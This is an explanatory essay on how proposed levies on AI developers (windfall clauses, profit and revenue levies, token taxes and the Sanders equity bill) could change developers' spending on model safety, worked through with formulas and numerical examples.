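# Levies on AI developers' profits and revenues, and their effect on safety spending

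## What the levies are and which spending they might change

AI developers are the companies that train and sell advanced artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Over the past decade, philosophers, campaigners, legislators and some of the companies' own executives have proposed that these developers hand over part of what they earn. A levy is any payment that a developer must make to others and that rises with its profit, revenue or value. A legislature can impose one as a tax, or a company can bind itself by contract to pay. The money would go to workers who lose their jobs, the creators of the text and images used to train models, or the public.

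The levies are rarely intended to improve safety. But the companies that would pay them also decide how long to test a model before release and how much computing power to use for research on its flaws. A levy changes both how much money these companies have and how much they stand to gain from each such decision, so it may lead a developer to take more or less care even if it was designed for another purpose. The effect depends largely on a few features of the levy's design, which are easiest to explain with a hypothetical company.

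### Base, rate, threshold and deduction

A levy's base is the amount it is charged on, such as revenue or profit. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of AI services in a year and spends $7 billion on staff, computing and other costs, leaving a profit of $3 billion. A 3% levy on revenue would cost it $300 million, and a levy on profit would need a 10% rate to raise the same amount. If the developer's costs rose to $11 billion, it would make a loss and owe nothing under the profit levy, but it would still owe $300 million under the revenue levy. Such losses are common in the industry. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax in the United States.

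A threshold is the level of the base below which the developer owes nothing. With a levy of 20% on profit above $1 billion, a company with $3 billion of profit pays 20% of $2 billion, or $400 million. Its marginal rate, the share of the next dollar that the levy takes, is 20%. Its average rate, the total payment divided by total profit, is about 13%. The average rate shows how much money the company has left, and so whether it can still afford a large safety team. The marginal rate shows how much the company keeps of a small increase in profit, and so whether a decision that produces the increase is worth taking. A developer with $900 million of profit this year has a marginal rate of zero but may expect a rate of 20% next year, so it has a reason to care which year a cost or a sale falls in.

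A cost is deductible if the company may subtract it from the base before calculating what it owes. Suppose the developer spends another $100 million on testing its models. Under the 20% profit levy, its profit falls to $2.9 billion and its payment to $380 million, so the owners bear only $80 million of the cost. Under the revenue levy, the payment stays at $300 million and the owners bear the full cost. But the profit levy also takes 20 cents of every dollar that the testing later earns or saves, so it may not encourage testing overall.

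### The family of levies

Seven arrangements recur in the proposals. They differ in whom they bind and how early in a company's life they start to cost it money.

| Levy | Who pays | On what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A developer that has signed a binding promise | Annual profit above a very high threshold | Only in years when profit passes the threshold |
| Windfall profits tax | Every company that the statute covers | Profit above a level that the statute treats as normal | Each year with such an excess |
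| Revenue levy | Developers, often only those above a certain size | Sales of AI services, with no deduction for costs | From the first taxable sale, in profit or in loss |
| Royalty pool | Developers that trained models on other people's works | Usually a percentage of revenue | Once the developer sells access to the model |
| Token tax | The seller of the model's services, who may pass the charge on to customers | Units of text processed, or the price of them | At each use |
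| Transfer of shares | The company, in stock; the existing shareholders bear the cost | The company's value | Usually once, when the transfer takes effect |
| Cap on investors' returns | Investors who accepted the cap | Payouts above a fixed multiple of the sum invested | After payouts reach that multiple |

Economists tend to prefer the windfall profits tax, at least in theory. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, argue that it would not discourage the use of AI, since a tax on a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact. They add that such windfalls are hard to capture and that substantial revenue may be years away. A true windfall is profit that investors would have invested without expecting. People who buy shares in AI developers at very high prices are presumably counting on very high profits, so those profits may not be a true windfall.

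A token tax can be either a fixed charge per token or a percentage of the tokens' value. A token is the small unit of data, often a word or part of one, in which a language model reads and writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define token taxes as surcharges on the use of a model, applied at the point of sale. Tom Steyer, when a candidate for governor of California, proposed a fixed charge of "a fraction of a cent" per unit. A bill by Representative Greg Casar of Texas would start at 2% of the tokens' value, or at 3% of AI revenue if that yields more, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. As token prices fall, a fixed charge becomes a larger share of the price. On a million tokens that sell for $2, a fixed charge of 10 cents amounts to 5%. If the price drops to 50 cents, the same charge amounts to 20%, while a percentage tax stays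 at the same rate. A percentage token tax is close to a revenue levy, and so is the 3% tax on revenue from model usage that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested.

Royalty pools also usually collect a charge on revenue. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (Open Future, 2026) sets out a European scheme of this kind. Share transfers and caps on returns, such as OpenAI's former cap, are less obviously levies, but they belong in this group because the amount transferred grows with the company's success. Above a cap, the investor's marginal rate is 100%.

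### The origin of the windfall clause

The windfall clause is the only one of these levies that was first proposed in writing about advanced AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, suggested it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as one way for a firm to honour the "common good principle", which holds that anyone who builds machines far more intelligent than people should do so for the benefit of all humanity. The firm would distribute profits to shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. Profits above the ceiling would go to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal moral criterion. Bostrom thought companies might first adopt the clause as a moral commitment and that law or treaty might follow.

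Bostrom's case for adopting the clause early was that it would cost next to nothing. Any particular firm is extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling, and managers and investors ordinarily ignore such remote possibilities. But if managers ignore the ceiling when they decide whether to sign, they will presumably also ignore it when they decide how long to test a model. The clause should therefore have no effect on safety decisions until profits come near enough to the ceiling for people to start planning around it.

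*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, developed the suggestion into a detailed proposal. Firms could choose to sign a contract that would bind them to donate part of their profits if those profits became historically unprecedented. As a rough threshold, the paper uses annual profits, before income tax, of at least 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, had reached about 0.06%. Instead of Bostrom's single ceiling, the paper sketches a "windfall function", a schedule of donation rates that rises in steps to 50%.

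Replacing the ceiling with a schedule changes a firm's incentive to earn more. Under Bostrom's version, the marginal rate jumps from zero to 100% at the ceiling, so a firm that reaches it has no financial reason to earn another dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues required that higher profits always leave a signatory better off, partly so that it would not hold its profits down on purpose. They also wanted the obligations to be light enough for signatories to keep up with firms that had not signed.

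O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the clause to address job losses, concentration of wealth and the turbulence of the transition to advanced AI, and to set a norm. Only the norm bears on how carefully a firm works. They thought signing would be a convincing and costly signal that the firm meant to develop AI ethically. But the clause's low expected cost makes it easy to sign and is part of their argument that it is lawful, so signing may not be a very costly signal.

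### Why levies became a political matter in 2026

For some years, only researchers discussed these levies. They became a political issue because of worry about jobs and the public budgets that depend on them. The US government expected to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion in corporate taxes in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). AI could shift income from heavily taxed wages to lightly taxed profits.

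As of mid-May 2026, nobody had formally introduced a bill in Congress to tax AI, Bloomberg Government reported. On June 18 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced one that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund. Casar's bill followed on August 6, and on the same day Senator Ron Wyden published a draft plan for an excise tax on data centres. Leddy describes both in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Not all the companies resisted, and by July OpenAI was in very preliminary conversations about giving the US government a 5% stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

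Republicans disagreed about taxing AI companies. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds said a tax would slow development or send it elsewhere, while Senator Josh Hawley called the effort to tax the companies "not bad". Democrats then won control of Congress from January 2027, and AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for a rush of bills on AI systems and data centres. In Europe, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur : mobilisation de plusieurs pays* (2026) reports that thirteen countries, led by Germany, called in early December for the EU to revise its copyright rules to make AI companies pay creators.

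A few of these plans would bear on safety directly. The Sanders bill would give a public commission voting shares that it could use to block corporate decisions. Axios points out that a government stake in OpenAI would give officials a financial interest in deciding whether to limit the release of one of its models. In most of the proposals, though, any effect on safety would be a side effect that depends on how the developer chooses to spend its money.

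### Four kinds of safety spending

Safety spending is whatever a developer gives up to make its systems less likely to cause harm. The simplest kind is money, such as salaries for safety researchers and for security staff who prevent model theft, and fees for outside evaluators. This spending appears in the accounts as a cost, so an auditor can find it.

Safety spending on computing power is harder to see because it can rise without changing a developer's total spending. A developer has a limited stock of chips at any moment, and those a safety team is using for experiments can't also train the next model or serve customers. If a developer with a computing budget of $4 billion moves 5% of it from product work to safety research, that research gets $200 million of resources, but total spending stays the same. The cost to the developer is what the chips would otherwise have earned, which it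 can only estimate.

A developer also spends on safety when it delays or restricts a product, because it gives up income, though this doesn't appear on any invoice. If a new model would bring in $200 million a month and the company holds it back for three months while testers look for faults, it loses $600 million of sales, less what it would have cost to serve the customers. It also gives up income if it sells a model only to vetted buyers or leaves a risky feature switched off.

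Finally, a developer may give up some capability for safety, by removing dangerous knowledge from a model's training data or by choosing a design whose workings people can inspect over one that performs better. The product is then worth less to some customers, perhaps permanently, and a less careful rival may overtake it. If the loss ever appears in the accounts, it will be as lower sales in later years, mixed with the effects of everything else that reduces sales.

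Different kinds of safety spending can move in opposite directions. A company could double its safety payroll and, in the same year, cut a month from its testing before release. Anyone judging by its accounts would see only an improvement. So a levy may change how safe the products are even if it leaves the safety budget unchanged.

### Four reasons to pay for it

A developer may spend on safety to avoid losses. A model that deletes a client's files or leaks the client's secrets leads to refunds, lawsuits and cancelled contracts. A good reputation can also lower costs. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. The study covers other industries and social responsibility in general, so it is at most a hint that careful AI developers recover some of their safety spending through lower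 wages.

Developers also spend on safety because customers demand it, and this spending can bring in revenue rather than only prevent losses. A bank that wants a model to handle payments will pay more for one that resists manipulation. Where a statute requires certain tests, developers run them to avoid a penalty or to be allowed to sell at all. Some founders, directors and employees would pay for precautions even at a loss because they think the technology is dangerous.

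A levy's effect on safety spending should depend on which of these motives is behind the spending. The levy may take a share of the losses avoided and sales gained, so for those motives the marginal rate and which costs are deductible matter most. A legal duty sets a minimum level of spending, which a levy should barely change as long as the authorities enforce the duty. Developers who act from conviction need money to do so, so the average rate matters more for them, along with how much investors will let the leadership spend. Reasoning from these definitions suggests that two developers facing an identical levy could react in opposite ways because they were being careful for different reasons.

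Most of the harm that worries people about advanced AI falls on outsiders, so developers largely leave it out of their calculations. Economists call this a negative externality, a cost borne "by others in society" (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026, *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*). Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and would, on average, save the developer $20 million in losses and everyone else $500 million. A developer that counts only its own money will decline it, and society forgoes a net gain of $470 million. Lawsuits make developers count some of the harm to outsiders, but victims may be unable to trace the cause, and shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $500 billion did $5 trillion of damage, others would bear at least nine tenths of the cost.

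None of the seven levies is based on harm. Wamhoff and colleagues list a token tax among the remedies for AI's externalities, but tokens measure use. At the same price, a developer would owe as much tax on a million tokens from a well-tested model as on a million from an untested one. A tax on data centres' electricity comes closer to taxing the harms of power generation, because those harms rise roughly with the electricity used. No proposed levy tracks the harm from accidents and misuse in this way, so a levy by itself does not add the missing $500 million to the developer's calculation. It can only change how the developer weighs the amounts already in that calculation, or how much money it has to spend.

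### Three fears and a hope

None of the American bills described above has become law, and nobody has yet observed how an AI developer responds to one. The effects discussed below are conjectures, though each has a mechanism that could produce it.

Levies could lead developers to cut safety spending. The payment leaves less cash, and managers under pressure may first cut work that brings in no revenue. Even for a company with plenty of cash, a levy may make a precaution unprofitable if it takes part of the benefit and allows no deduction for the cost.

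Developers might also postpone safety spending. Under the 20% levy on profit above $1 billion, spending $100 million on testing saves a company $20 million in levy in a year when its profit is well above the threshold, and nothing in a year when its profit is below it. A young developer that expects to become very profitable could therefore gain by delaying the testing, and may release risky models in the meantime. Several of the proposals create this incentive because their rates rise with time or with profit.

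The third fear is that a company will change its accounting but not its conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw signatories keeping profits artificially low through unnecessary capital expenditure, or assigning them to affiliated companies outside the contract. Wamhoff and colleagues expect AI companies to make profits appear in countries that hardly tax them, as other technology companies do. In an interview that TaxProf Blog reproduces, Casar proposed taxing tokens or revenue, whichever is higher, to address the risk that companies would redefine the token. If a levy gave relief for safety spending, developers would have another reason to relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

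Sharing the gains might, however, make developers less hurried. If several companies are racing to build the most capable system and the winner gets nearly all the gains, each has reason to skip a test that would delay it by a month. If the winner would get $1,000 billion and the loser nothing, a levy that gives half the prize to the public cuts the gap between them to $500 billion. If the loser gets $200 billion of the public's half, the gap shrinks to $300 billion, and a company risks less by spending a month on testing. This example assumes that the companies are racing for money and that the levy applies to all of them. Some developers may care more about stopping a rival they distrust from getting there first, and a smaller prize would change little for them.

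## Working out what a levy on profit does to a safety decision

A developer that cares only about money and pays no levy will spend on safety until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. The return comes from avoiding accidents or winning customers. Each further dollar returns less than the one before, because testers tend to find the most obvious flaws first.

Suppose safety spending of s brings the developer b(s) = 20√s, with both amounts in millions of dollars. Spending $25 million then brings in $100 million, and spending $100 million brings in $200 million. The return on one more dollar, b′(s) = 10/√s, is $2 when spending is $25 million and $1 when it is $100 million, so the developer stops at $100 million. Going on to $144 million would cost another $44 million and bring in only $40 million more.

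### Benefits that customers keep

A developer may spend too little on safety even if nobody outside the market is at risk, because its customers get part of the benefit and may not pay for all of it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this problem mathematically. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears any fine or loss of reputation, and the provider pays nothing directly.

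The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over the access fee, decides how much training to add for its own purposes, and finally decides how much to sell. A safer model benefits the provider only because firms will pay more for access, and the higher fee gives it only a fraction of what they gain. The provider bears the whole cost of its training, so it may do less than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

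The shortfall can be large. Suppose the provider charges subscriptions and gets half of its customers' gain, and the usefulness of its training grows with the square root of the amount. By Tsoy's formulas, it does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry, if the customers also do some of their own. The customers would gain by jointly paying for more, but each bargains alone. They generally spend more on their own training than is best for the industry, because part of what a firm gains from a safer product is taken from its rivals.

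Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike, that none can drive out the others, and that accidents become steadily rarer as training data grow. The analysis covers faults such as toxic output and unqualified advice and excludes catastrophic risks. It therefore gives a reason to expect firms to spend too little on ordinary product safety, but it does not measure the shortfall, which harm to outsiders would widen.

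A levy on the provider's profit, at a constant rate and with all costs deductible, would leave the fees and the training in Tsoy's model unchanged, because it would take the same fraction of the profit whatever the provider did. Below, b(s) is the money that reaches the developer after customers and outsiders have kept their shares.

### Adding the levy

Let R be the developer's profit before it counts safety spending or the benefits of that spending. Its profit is then R + b(s) − s. A levy at rate t, with safety spending fully deductible, leaves the owners with

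(1 − t)[R + b(s) − s].

Since 1 − t is a fixed number above zero, the level of spending that maximizes the bracket also maximizes the whole expression. In the example that level is still $100 million. The levy makes the owners poorer, but spending more or less on safety would not make them any richer.

Now suppose that the people in charge also want safety for reasons that never appear in the accounts, such as conscience or fear of a disaster. Let v(s) be what this is worth to them in dollars, meaning the most they would give up from the owners' profit after the levy. The levy takes no part of v(s), because nobody can tax a clear conscience. The people in charge choose s to maximise

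(1 − t)[R + b(s) − s] + v(s).

At the best level of spending, one more dollar leaves this total unchanged. The dollar adds b′(s) to profit and takes away 1, and the owners keep 1 − t of the difference. It also adds v′(s), the value that the people in charge put on the extra safety. So

(1 − t)[b′(s) − 1] + v′(s) = 0,

and dividing by 1 − t gives

b′(s) + v′(s)/(1 − t) = 1.

The rate t appears only in the denominator under v′(s). A profit levy therefore doesn't change how much a developer spends on safety to make money, but it makes spending from conviction cheaper. At a rate of 50%, a dollar of profit given up for safety costs the owners 50 cents, so conviction counts twice as much in the decision as it would without the levy.

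A safety programme that costs $100 million and earns $120 million gains the owners $20 million without a levy and $10 million with a 50% levy, so the developer runs it in either case. Another programme costs $100 million and earns $80 million, but the managers value it at $15 million for its own sake. Without a levy, the owners would lose $20 million, which is more than the programme is worth to the managers, so the managers reject it. With the levy, the owners would lose only $10 million, which is less than that value, so the managers approve it.

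The same thing happens when the developer chooses a total budget. If b(s) is again 20√s and v(s) is 4√s, the formula gives these results:

| Levy rate | Safety spending for money alone | Safety spending for money and from conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | $144 million |
| 20% | $100 million | $156 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $196 million |
| 80% | $100 million | $400 million |

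The amounts depend on the functions chosen for the example, but the pattern follows from the derivation. No one has yet tested the pattern on an AI developer.

The formula also covers safety measures that never appear as a cost. If a delayed release costs a developer $600 million of profit, the owners lose $300 million, because a 50% levy would have taken the other half. The same is true of chips that the developer moves from paying customers to safety research. Neither needs a tax official to approve a deduction, because the levy applies only to profit the company makes.

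The levy does much less to encourage precautions that mainly protect outsiders. The $50 million precaution from the earlier example saves the developer only $20 million, so taking it loses the company $30 million. A 50% levy cuts the owners' loss to $15 million, and managers who would give up $20 million for the public's sake will now take it. But managers who care only about money will refuse at any levy rate below 100%, because the precaution still loses the owners money.

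### When the lower price has no effect

The levy also leaves the company with less money to spend on what it believes in. This effect doesn't appear in the formula, where every dollar of profit has the same value however few are left.

Suppose a company earns $1 billion, and its board lets the managers give up 5% of the owners' profit on safety programmes that lose money. Without a levy, the managers can lose $50 million on them. Under a 50% levy, the owners' profit is $500 million, and the managers may give up $25 million of it. But each dollar the company loses costs the owners only 50 cents, so the managers can still lose $50 million.

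Investors may instead insist on a fixed return. If they demand $480 million a year, the managers can lose up to $520 million without the levy. With the levy, the owners have only $20 million to spare, enough to cover $40 million of losses. So the levy could raise or lower spending from conviction, depending on how much freedom investors give the managers and how close the company is to running short of cash.

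A levy also reduces the profit owners lose when a chief executive acts on other convictions, including some that are bad for safety. Suppose an extra round of testing costs $100 million and earns $110 million, but it delays a launch, and the chief executive would give up $8 million of the owners' profit to be first. Without a levy, the chief executive runs the test because the owners gain $10 million. A 50% levy cuts that gain to $5 million, so the chief executive skips the test. In the formula, v′(s) is negative for this chief executive, and the levy magnifies it just as it magnifies a positive one.

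The levy's effect also depends on how much a firm's leaders value the money it takes. Leaders who sign a windfall clause have chosen to give the money away and may think it well spent. If they value a donated dollar as highly as a dollar kept, spending on safety is as great a sacrifice to them as it would be without the levy. If they value a donated dollar at 60 cents, a 50% levy affects their decisions only as much as a 20% levy would if they thought the money wasted. A voluntary clause should therefore do less than a tax at the same rate to encourage safety spending from conviction.

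### The conditions for neutrality

Howitt and Sinn (1989), in *Gradual Reforms of Capital Income Taxation*, trace the result about profit-seeking spending to E. Cary Brown, who in 1948 analysed a tax that lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment at once. At a rate of 50%, the government in effect pays half the cost and takes half the proceeds, so an investment worth making without the tax is still worth making with it.

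Much of the later work concerns mines and oil fields. Boadway and Keen (2009), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design*, define economic rent as the amount by which a payment exceeds the minimum needed to get something done. They write that a government can tax rent at just under 100% without changing what anyone does. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, extend the argument to AI, where rents may come from monopoly or from datasets that nobody can replicate. They think a corporate income tax could capture these rents if its deductions exempted the normal return on capital, though they concede that rents and normal returns are hard to tell apart in practice.

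These results assume that companies aim only to maximize profit. If managers have other aims, a rate close to 100% is far from neutral. At 99%, a $10 million office refurbishment that earns nothing costs the owners only $100,000 after the levy, so managers may approve it. They may approve any amount of safety research for the same reason.

Even when a company wants only money, a levy on profit leaves its decisions unchanged only if the levy allows for the cost of projects that fail. Boadway and Keen give the example of a company that spends $10 million on exploration, with a 10% chance of finding a deposit worth $160 million. Before any levy, the company gains $6 million on average. If it can deduct the exploration cost only when it succeeds, a levy of more than $60 million, or 40% of the $150 million profit, would make exploration lose money on average.

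Safety research is a similar gamble, since most new methods for finding faults in a model probably won't work. With the same figures, a 50% levy with no relief for failures would turn an average gain of $6 million into an average loss of $1.5 million. If the government also bore half the cost of each failure, the average gain would be $3 million and the research would go ahead. A large profitable company gets this relief automatically by deducting the loss from its other profits, but a young company without profits needs a refund.

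Governments dislike paying refunds to companies that lose money. In 1975 Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed a tax on mining and oil projects without such refunds. A company carries its losses forward with interest and pays tax only once the project has earned them back. This is nearly as good as a refund if the project eventually succeeds, but the company gets nothing if it never does.

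Deductions also have to keep their value over time. Suppose a developer buys $100 million of chips for safety testing and deducts $25 million at the end of each of the next four years. At an interest rate of 10%, those deductions are worth about $79 million today, so the levy falls partly on the cost of the chips. Boadway and Bruce showed in *A General Proposition on the Design of a Neutral Business Tax* that immediate deduction is one of many neutral designs. The developer can instead spread the cost over several years if it may also deduct interest on the part not yet written off. In the example, it would deduct $35 million in the first year, then $32.5 million, $30 million and $27.5 million, which together are worth $100 million today.

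The windfall clause does not meet this standard. O'Keefe and colleagues define profit as income before income taxes, which is calculated without deducting the return that shareholders require on their money. The deduction for testing equipment bought with shareholders' money would therefore be too small.

The rate also has to stay the same. Bond and Devereux, in *On the design of a neutral business tax under uncertainty*, showed that a neutral tax must treat profits and losses alike and charge a known, constant rate, even when a company may go bankrupt. If the rate is 20% this year and 50% next year, the $100 million programme that earns $120 million costs the owners $80 million now and brings them $60 million later, so they lose money on it. Howitt and Sinn found that when companies foresee changes in the rate, a tax of Brown's kind can distort their decisions more than an ordinary income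 tax. A schedule that rises with profit, like the windfall clause's, causes similar trouble. *The right tax at the right time* explains that the government then takes a larger share of big gains than it bears of losses, so it is no longer a proportional partner in each investment.

Governments also find it hard to commit to a constant rate. Boadway and Keen describe how a state offers mining companies generous terms before they dig, then has a reason to raise the tax once they have invested. AI developers have likewise sunk enormous sums into data centres and trained models. Even if today's rate is low and flat, a developer that expects a higher one may plan its safety spending around the increase.

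Finally, a levy on profit is neutral only if the company can raise money for every project worth doing. A developer that funds its research from past profits and can't borrow will have to drop some good projects when a levy takes part of those profits.

### Harm beyond what a company can pay

Lawsuits bring some of the harm to outsiders into b(s), but only up to what the company can pay. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to be careful, because it pays nothing for harm beyond its assets.

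Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets could cause an accident that does $500 billion of harm. A precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by one in a thousand saves society $500 million on average, but it saves the developer only $100 million, a thousandth of its assets. The developer will take the precaution if it costs $80 million but not if it costs $200 million, although society would still gain $300 million at the higher cost.

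A levy can make this worse by shrinking the assets. Suppose all of the developer's assets came from past profits and a 50% levy has cut them to $50 billion. The precaution now saves the developer only $50 million. If the levy still applies and the $80 million cost is fully deductible, the owners bear $40 million of it and the developer goes ahead, as it would have without the levy. But if the developer makes no profit that year and gets no refund, the owners bear the full $80 million and the developer declines. So the levy weakens the incentive when the share of the assets it has taken is larger than the share of the precaution's cost that the deduction gives back.

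In either case, victims of an accident can recover $50 billion from the developer instead of $100 billion, which leaves them worse off unless the government has kept the levy's proceeds to compensate them.

### The Sanders bill: a half-owner with votes

A transfer of shares can work much like a profit levy. If the government owns half of a company and takes no part in running it, the other owners get half of each gain and bear half of each loss. A 50% profit levy with refunds would put them in the same position, so the same formula applies with t at 50%. The public fund in Senator Sanders's bill would own half of each large AI company, but it would also have voting rights.

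The bill, S. 4825, has one sponsor and went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day it was introduced, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). By August it had gone no further. Sanders does not expect it to pass, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026). Unless it passes before the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to introduce it again. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that if the bill became law, the companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

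The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI. It applies to developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, owners of large data centres, and makers of AI chips and advanced robots. Each company would have to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the total, so a company with one billion shares would issue another billion. The company would pay no cash, so the transfer itself would not reduce its safety budget or the assets that accident victims could claim.

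Sanders's Senate office calls the tax one-time in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, but the bill also taxes later issues of shares. Whenever a company issued shares to new investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. This makes the tax unlike a neutral profit levy. If a company pays for a $100 million safety programme from its own cash, the private owners bear half the cost and get half the benefit. If it raises the $100 million by selling shares, it must also give the fund $100 million of shares for nothing. The existing owners then give up $200 million, of which the private owners bear $100 million. The private owners still get only half the benefit, so the programme has to bring in $200 million before they gain.

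That would be hardest on developers that lose money and depend on new investors. It would also make paying staff in shares more expensive, including safety researchers. The bill would also require companies to separate their AI business from any other business within 90 days, so an AI laboratory inside a larger company would lose its parent's funding and might have to sell shares of its own.

The fund might eventually take cash out of the companies. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion if the fund is worth $7 trillion, as Sanders estimates. If all of that came from dividends, the companies would have to pay the other shareholders the same amount, for a total of $700 billion. The fund could instead sell some of its shares, as *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* suggests. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who wrote it, proposed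 the equity tax on which Sanders based the bill.

The fund's votes could change safety decisions more than the money does. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. Half the votes would normally be enough to block a shareholder resolution, though not to pass one. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chose could pursue those goals even against the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for it.

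Such directors could take account of harm that the private owners ignore. If the other half-owner were silent, the same $50 million precaution would lose the private owners $15 million, so they would have no reason to take it, but directors with a duty to public safety would have a reason to vote for it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the voluntary arrangement that President Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman have discussed to produce non-voting stakes or rights to a share of revenue instead. A non-voting stake would affect safety decisions only by changing the owners' share of gains and losses.

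But the commission might not use its votes for safety. Every American would receive payments that rose with the value of AI companies, so commissioners could come under pressure to approve a profitable release. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government can't regulate companies neutrally while it owns part of them, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The bill also forbids the commission from voting its shares to coordinate how rival companies compete. The commission could press one developer to delay a dangerous model, but it probably could not arrange for all developers to delay together.

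## Working out what a levy on revenue does to a safety decision

Under a levy on profit, the government shares in every cost as well as in revenue, so a developer that cares only about money can ignore the levy when it sets its safety budget. A levy on revenue takes a share of sales but covers none of the costs. If a developer spends $100 million on testing, its owners pay the full amount whatever the rate, and the levy takes a share of any revenue the testing brings in.

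Legislators have reasons to choose a revenue levy despite this drawback. In Tax Notes Talk's *Taxing Generative AI*, Bearer-Friend recalls that Facebook and Amazon made losses at first, so income tax did not become a factor for them until they were already huge. A revenue levy collects money from the first sale. Casar, in the interview on TaxProf Blog, adds that a company's profits may have nothing to do with AI, while a tax on AI sales would raise more as AI displaced more workers.

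### Sales, savings and conscience

The profit formula put everything that safety spending brings in into one term, b(s). A revenue levy treats new sales and avoided costs differently, so they need separate terms. Let R(s) now be the developer's revenue when it spends s on safety, and let ℓ(s) be the costs that the spending avoids, such as damages and repairs. As before, v(s) is what the safety is worth to the people in charge for its own sake. If C is all the developer's other costs and r is the rate of the levy, they choose s to maximise

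(1 − r)R(s) + ℓ(s) − s − C + v(s).

At the best level of spending, one more dollar adds exactly as much as it costs:

(1 − r)R′(s) + ℓ′(s) + v′(s) = 1.

A revenue levy shrinks only the first term, so it weakens the motive to make a product safer in order to sell more of it. It does not change the motives of avoiding losses and acting from conviction. A profit levy does not change either financial motive, but it makes it cheaper for a developer to act from conviction.

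In the earlier example, spending s million dollars on safety brought the developer a benefit of 20√s million dollars, and the best budget was $100 million. If all of the benefit comes from sales, a 3% revenue levy cuts the best budget to $94 million and a 20% levy cuts it to $64 million. If half comes from sales and half from avoided costs, the same levies cut it to $97 million and $81 million. If all of it comes from avoided costs, the best budget stays at $100 million.

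It is fairer to compare the two bases using levies that raise the same amount, as 10% of profit and 3% of revenue do in the first section's example. In the last section, the developer that acted partly from conviction spent $144 million on safety without a levy. The 10% profit levy would increase that to $149 million, and the 3% revenue levy would reduce it to $137 million if the money all came from sales. These figures depend on the square-root functions, but the direction of each change follows from the formulas.

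### Four decisions

The table gives the owners' gain or loss from four decisions, in millions of dollars.

| Decision | No levy | 3% revenue levy | 20% revenue levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend $100 million on safety and gain $120 million in sales | +20 | +16.4 | −4 |
| Spend $100 million on safety and avoid $120 million in damages | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Delay a release, losing $500 million in sales and saving $300 million in costs | −200 | −185 | −100 |
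| Move chips from customers to safety research, losing $100 million in sales and avoiding $90 million in damages | −10 | −7 | +10 |

In the first case, a 3% levy leaves the developer with $116.4 million of the new sales, so it still runs the programme. A 20% levy leaves it with only $96 million, so it drops the programme. To break even, a programme that costs $100 million must bring in $103.1 million of sales at 3% and $125 million at 20%.

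A levy on revenue lowers the cost of delaying a release, because the developer would have owed the levy on the sales it gives up. In the table, delay loses $500 million in sales, of which $200 million would have been profit. A 20% levy would have taken $100 million of that profit, so it halves the cost of delay. Managers willing to sacrifice $150 million for a safer release would therefore accept the delay at 20%, but not at 3% or without a levy. The levy cuts the cost of delay by a larger share when margins are thinner. The margin in the table is 40%, but on a product with a 10% margin, even a 3% levy cuts the cost by 30%, and a 20% levy makes the product unprofitable to release. A high enough rate would therefore stop some launches, but they would be launches of low-margin products, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones.

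Chips work in a similar way. A developer that already owns them pays for them whether they serve customers or run safety experiments, so switching them to experiments costs only the lost sales, which the levy makes less valuable. Lost sales are also the cost of refusing to sell to unvetted buyers, or of choosing a safer design that customers like less. A revenue levy therefore pushes a developer away from safety measures it has to buy and towards those that reduce its sales, so it could spend less on safety staff while also slowing its releases.

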